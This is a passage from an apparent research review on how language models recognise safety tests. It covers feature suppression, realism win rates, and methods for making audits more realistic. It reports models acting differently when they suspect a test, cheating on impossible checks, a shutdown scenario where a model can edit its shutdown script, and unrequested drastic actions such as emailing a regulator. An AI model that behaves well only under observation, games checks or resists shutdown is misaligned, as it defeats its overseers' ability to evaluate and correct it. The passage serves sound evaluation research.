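Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides the most direct evidence about behaviour. Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one using a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Dugan and colleagues applied to detectors. Some of the features whose activity on tests of misbehaviour grew most during post-training concerned fakery. One, which Anthropic labelled "Fake or suspicious content", responds to false statements and invented terms. Another, "Machine-generated text", responds to text that seems synthetic, boilerplate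 or nonsensical.

The "Machine-generated text" feature increased more than any other on a set of blackmail scenarios. Anthropic measured activity over both the scenarios and the model's answers, so the increase could partly reflect the model's own remarks about testing. On another set, synthetic "honeypot" scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, Anthropic measured activity on the prompts alone. "Fake or suspicious content" increased the most and "Machine-generated text" ranked ninth, so the model was representing the scenarios as artificial before it answered. The "Machine-generated text" feature also makes the model more likely to write "lorem", from the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", so it may have little to do with the subtler habits of LLM prose.

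Anthropic then suppressed these and other features and directions, one at a time, while the model answered 100 honeypot prompts. Without suppression, over 80% of its responses included a remark that it seemed to be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Each suppression made such remarks less common. The misbehaviour rate rose to 8–9% in the worst case, but most suppressions gave 1–5% or none. Suppressing ten random features reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model probably doesn't explain the rise by itself.

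The effect varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Longer tests with an auditor model also showed more misbehaviour, especially when Anthropic suppressed "Fake or suspicious content". The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and seldom pursued goals of its own. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Baek and colleagues propose instead that models try to behave as researchers seem to expect.

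Suppressing features may also have weakened the model's reasoning, and a feature can represent more than its label suggests. Anthropic therefore checked whether the four features it had singled out, including the two about fakery, predicted behaviour when they were not suppressed. It used 1,000 answers from the earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned testing too often. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

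## What happens when test scenarios are made more realistic

Suppressing a model's internal signs of suspicion requires access to its internals, which outside testers seldom have. They can instead try to make the scenario more realistic. To check whether that works, several recent studies measure realism with the realism win rate.

### The realism win rate

A judge model reads two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and picks the one that seems more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test transcript. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used sets of 25 to 30 real transcripts for these comparisons. A test transcript picked in 5 of 25 comparisons would have a win rate of 20%.

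A judge that sees no difference has to guess, so the ideal win rate is 50%. At 10%, the judge classifies 90% of the pairs correctly, much like a detector with an AUROC of 0.90. A rate far above 50% means that the judge detects a difference but misinterprets it, and a later model might interpret it correctly.

Kissane and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate single transcripts from 0 to 10, but it sometimes confidently rated real programming sessions as tests. Comparing each test with a real transcript corrects for this general suspicion, but only if the real transcripts cover similar situations. When Sonnet 4.5 was given only real transcripts to compare, it tended to pick harmful chats as the tests and programming sessions as real. Even a flawless imitation of a harmful chat would therefore score below 50% against ordinary programming sessions. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias.

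The order of the two transcripts also affects the result. Menon, who calls the measure fragile, compared ten Petri transcripts with ten chats from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the Petri transcripts' win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second in the pair. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but took the same transcript for genuine research work when it came second.

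Menon recommends balancing the order, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript in 40% of pairs regardless of content and judges the rest correctly. Tests then win 40% of the time when they come second and never when they come first, for an average of 20%, even though the judge identified the test in every pair it judged by content. Something similar may have happened in Menon's study. When the judges rated each transcript alone, no test scored higher than any real chat, but in pairs with balanced order, the tests still won 28–45% of the time with Sonnet and 4–7% with Opus. A win rate near 50% can therefore come from a realistic test or from a poor judge.

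The wording of the judge's instructions could matter too. Menon used a shorter version of the instructions from Kissane and colleagues, which left out the statement that one transcript came from a test of the assistant's behaviour, but did not compare the two versions. Replacing the WildChat chats with other chats from the same collection made little difference.

### More human-like user messages

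A companion experiment in Anthropic's fellowship programme most directly examined whether an auditor model's prose reveals that a scenario is a test. The researchers used base models to write the user's messages because base models write more like people than post-trained models do.

Researchers took the opening messages of many WildChat conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a short description of each one. They then trained two base models to turn the descriptions back into the original messages, using 200,000 pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 20,000 for DeepSeek V3.1. A third base model, Llama 3.1 405B, was given many such pairs in its prompt instead of extra training. Claude Opus 4.5 was then shown pairs of real and generated messages and asked to pick the real one. It was much worse at telling the base models' messages from real ones than it was with Haiku's, even when Haiku had been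 given many examples. All the generators did worse on requests to a coding assistant, which are unlike most of WildChat.

Next, the researchers gave Petri's auditor the Llama 405B generator as a tool. The auditor described a message, received several drafts and sent one to the tested model, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran ten conversations for each of five scenarios about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or give in to them. For comparison, they used 25 real WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

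The win rate of first messages rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the win rate of whole transcripts did not improve.

The judge's written reasons for picking out a test help to explain this. It cited unrealistic user behaviour, such as a person in crisis writing long and perfectly coherent messages, in 21% of cases without the generator and 7% with it. It still often cited harmful content and neat story arcs. Real users in distress rarely go through a tidy sequence of steps that seems to probe the assistant's reasoning.

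The generator could change only how the user said things, while the auditor still determined what the user said and when. The judge had flagged the user's behaviour in only about a fifth of cases, so fixing that behaviour could not have changed most of its verdicts.

When the judge wrongly picked the real conversation as the test, it often cited harmful content but seldom a neat story arc or an unrealistic user. Neat arcs therefore seem to be a real difference between the auditor's conversations and people's, whereas the judge treats harmful content as a sign of a test in both.

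This is good evidence that human-like wording is not enough, at least for long conversations about sycophancy, but it doesn't show that wording is irrelevant. The judge, Sonnet 4.5, was very sensitive to order in Menon's study, and a more accurate judge might still have detected flaws in the first messages. Wording may also matter more once a test has no larger flaws.

### Real prompts, tools and code

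Kissane and colleagues instead made the test's surroundings more realistic. They gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tools and code to search, copy and adapt, so it didn't have to make up its own.

Five scenarios about reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a successful result, were made more realistic. Each scenario contained a real software bug and an automated check that no honest repair could pass. The user asked the model to fix the bug and leave the checks alone, so a model that edited the impossible check was cheating. Over 50 conversations, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, tested model and judge.

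For one scenario, the team also counted the tells that the judge mentioned when it correctly identified a test:

| Tell | Effect of the real material |
|---|---|
| The transcript is "too clean" | Much rarer |
| The user behaves unrealistically | Rarer |
| The pressure on the model seems artificial | Rarer |
| Tool results contradict one another | Slightly more common |

The contradictions probably increased because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of than one it made up. Nothing in the list is specifically about prose, although unrealistic behaviour could include how a user writes.

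The 32.8% figure depends on the judge. Menon had Petri's auditor use the same kind of material in scenarios about shutdown and scheming, and ran a pilot of 50 comparisons with Opus 4.5 as the judge. Opus never picked a test as the real transcript, even when the test came second. Those scenarios are harder to make believable than scenarios about a software bug, so the pilot doesn't contradict the improvement that Kissane and colleagues found.

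They had the same difficulty with their own shutdown scenario, in which the tested model receives an alert that a newer version is about to replace it. The model can edit the script that will shut it down. Even with real prompts, tools and code, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. On three ordinary programming tasks, by contrast, the real material consistently helped.

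This fits the distinction Souly and colleagues drew between task-driven and environment-driven cues, since real code can't make a strange situation ordinary. But the rewrite did help, even though it kept the threat of shutdown, so part of what looks like an unavoidable task-driven cue may be the result of a badly written scenario.

### Checking and rewriting the auditor's work

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had already combined better scenarios with a check on the auditor. A classifier checks each of the auditor's planned actions before the tested model sees it, and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic's staff also revised the scenario instructions by hand. They added specific and varied names and places, removed wording that implied a lack of oversight, and moved opportunities to misbehave to later and less obvious points. When instructions were vague, the auditor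 had often filled in unrealistic details.

Anthropic tested both changes on ten models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the median drop in spoken evaluation awareness was 21.7% with the new scenarios alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative drops, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned testing in 20% of conversations would mention it in about 10.5%. If the two changes removed unrelated cues, the combined drop would be roughly 51% (1 − 0.783 × 0.628), so they seem to overlap only a little. Anthropic expected the changes to reduce unspoken awareness too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

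*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes critique refinement, a method in which the tested model helps design its own test. The auditor drafts its next action, and a second copy of the tested model explains how to make the draft look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks the more realistic of the two versions. At every turn of the conversation in the main experiments, four drafts each went through two rounds of this process, and a knock-out contest then selected one of the four results.

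*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports these results for 149 scenarios:

| Tested model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

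The rate roughly tripled for the two Claude models, but every rate stayed far below 50%. Each model judged its own tests, so the low figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may mean they are better judges rather than that their tests were less realistic. A separate experiment with 11 rounds of criticism included an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its win rate rose from 66% to 83%, which means it was usually wrong about which transcript was the test.

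The same experiment shows that a model can often recognize tests without mentioning them. Opus 4.7's score for unprompted remarks about testing fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, but its win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, meaning it could still identify the test in 89% of pairs when asked.

Critique refinement can also pull a test away from its purpose, because the most realistic next step is often to drop the strange part of the scenario. This problem was worst for GPT-5.5, where a judge's score for how well the conversations followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5's own criticism caused the drop, since only 9% of its comments took the test's aim into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism remained in scenarios where the auditor followed its instructions, so departures from them don't explain all of the gains.

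### Testing inside real coding software

Another technique in the same study, DISH, runs the tested model inside software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The software supplies its real system prompt and tools, while the auditor still writes the user's messages and invents the tool results. Anthropic describes DISH as an add-on to the third version of Petri, which it has handed to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs.

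On 24 versions of 12 coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were not statistically significant. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest rate for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5. DISH alone hardly changed how much the models remarked on being tested.

Most of those scenarios were unusual, with chances to sabotage a competitor or copy the model to another machine. The researchers therefore also started simulations from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions, so that each simulation had the same task as the session it was compared with. Even then, neither technique alone brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

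This makes the earlier result from Souly and colleagues look less reassuring. In their simulations of ordinary programming tasks, a pre-release Opus 4.5 identified the test only 62% of the time, giving the simulations a win rate of 38%. The studies used different software and transcripts, so the lower rates may not be entirely due to the newer models. But imperfect simulation is clearly still a problem, even when nothing in the task suggests a test.

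### Reusing real conversations

Testers can avoid most of these problems by not simulating the user. OpenAI takes a real conversation with an existing model, keeps everything up to and including one of the user's messages, and has a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* applies this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases, after software removed identifying information.

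When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts, it labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9–100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones, and the two differed by at most a factor of 2.6 on all three measures of evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that it mainly noticed the format of the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

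Replaying also lets OpenAI check its test results against what happens after release. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For some kinds of disallowed content, OpenAI also compared replaying with older tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Replaying was right 92% of the time, while the older tests were right 54% of the time. Some predictions had large errors. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched for something, in 1.7 of 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2.

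Tool use is harder to replay than chat because a new model may run a command that the old one never tried. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 simulate the results of such commands in its employees' coding sessions. Without extra help, the simulated endings had a win rate of 11.6%. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, past results of similar commands and read-only versions of network services. At that rate, the judge, also based on GPT-5.4, practically could not tell simulated endings from real ones. However, both transcripts in each pair were identical until the final turn, so the simulator had far less to fake than Petri's auditor does.

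The main weakness of replaying is that it covers only situations that have already occurred. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. An opportunity to disable a monitoring system may never appear. The study of critique refinement also describes LURE, which replays a real working session and adds a test request at the end. The added request supplies the missing opportunity to misbehave, but it may again look out of place.

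### Effects on behaviour

If models behave well mainly because they recognise tests, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when its tests became much more realistic by the judge's standard. The older Sonnet 3.7's cheating rate rose slightly, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

In the tests of Petri 2.0, most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took drastic action on their own initiative less often, but Anthropic found from the transcripts that some had missed the opportunities to act, because its staff had moved these later in the scenarios and surrounded them with routine material.

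Critique refinement had small effects in opposite directions, as the table above shows. It made the conversations longer, more gradual and less blatant for every model, but the models responded differently. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the standard tests consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when the evidence of wrongdoing was overwhelming, someone had bluntly ordered it to stand down and it had nobody else to tell. These conditions seldom arose together in realistic conversations. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the standard tests but went along with similar harm when it was part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning.

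Making a scenario more realistic also changes what happens in it, and either change could affect behaviour. The results therefore don't show that the Claude models had been performing for the test and GPT-5.5 had not. The same study mentions Gram, a set of tests for Google's Gemini agents, in which sabotage fell almost to zero. Gram's developers had both made the environments more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave, so realism may not have caused the drop.

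A cleaner experiment keeps the scenario fixed and changes only what the model has reason to believe. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does roughly this, adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, which states that the task is part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, which peralice calls very tentative, and an outright statement is a far stronger cue than a tidy codebase. Still, it suggests that the lack of any effect in Sonnet 4.5 may not hold for newer models.

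Developers' reports also point to growing awareness. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions significantly more often than earlier models did that it is being tested. Anthropic also calls the rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 significant, and adds that the model doesn't always state this awareness. The company broadened its tests for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable, and says readers should consider that result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

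The most detailed figures concern Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated tests and looked for cases where awareness of a test seemed to influence a specific choice. It found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure could come from a model that behaves either better or worse in tests than in real use.
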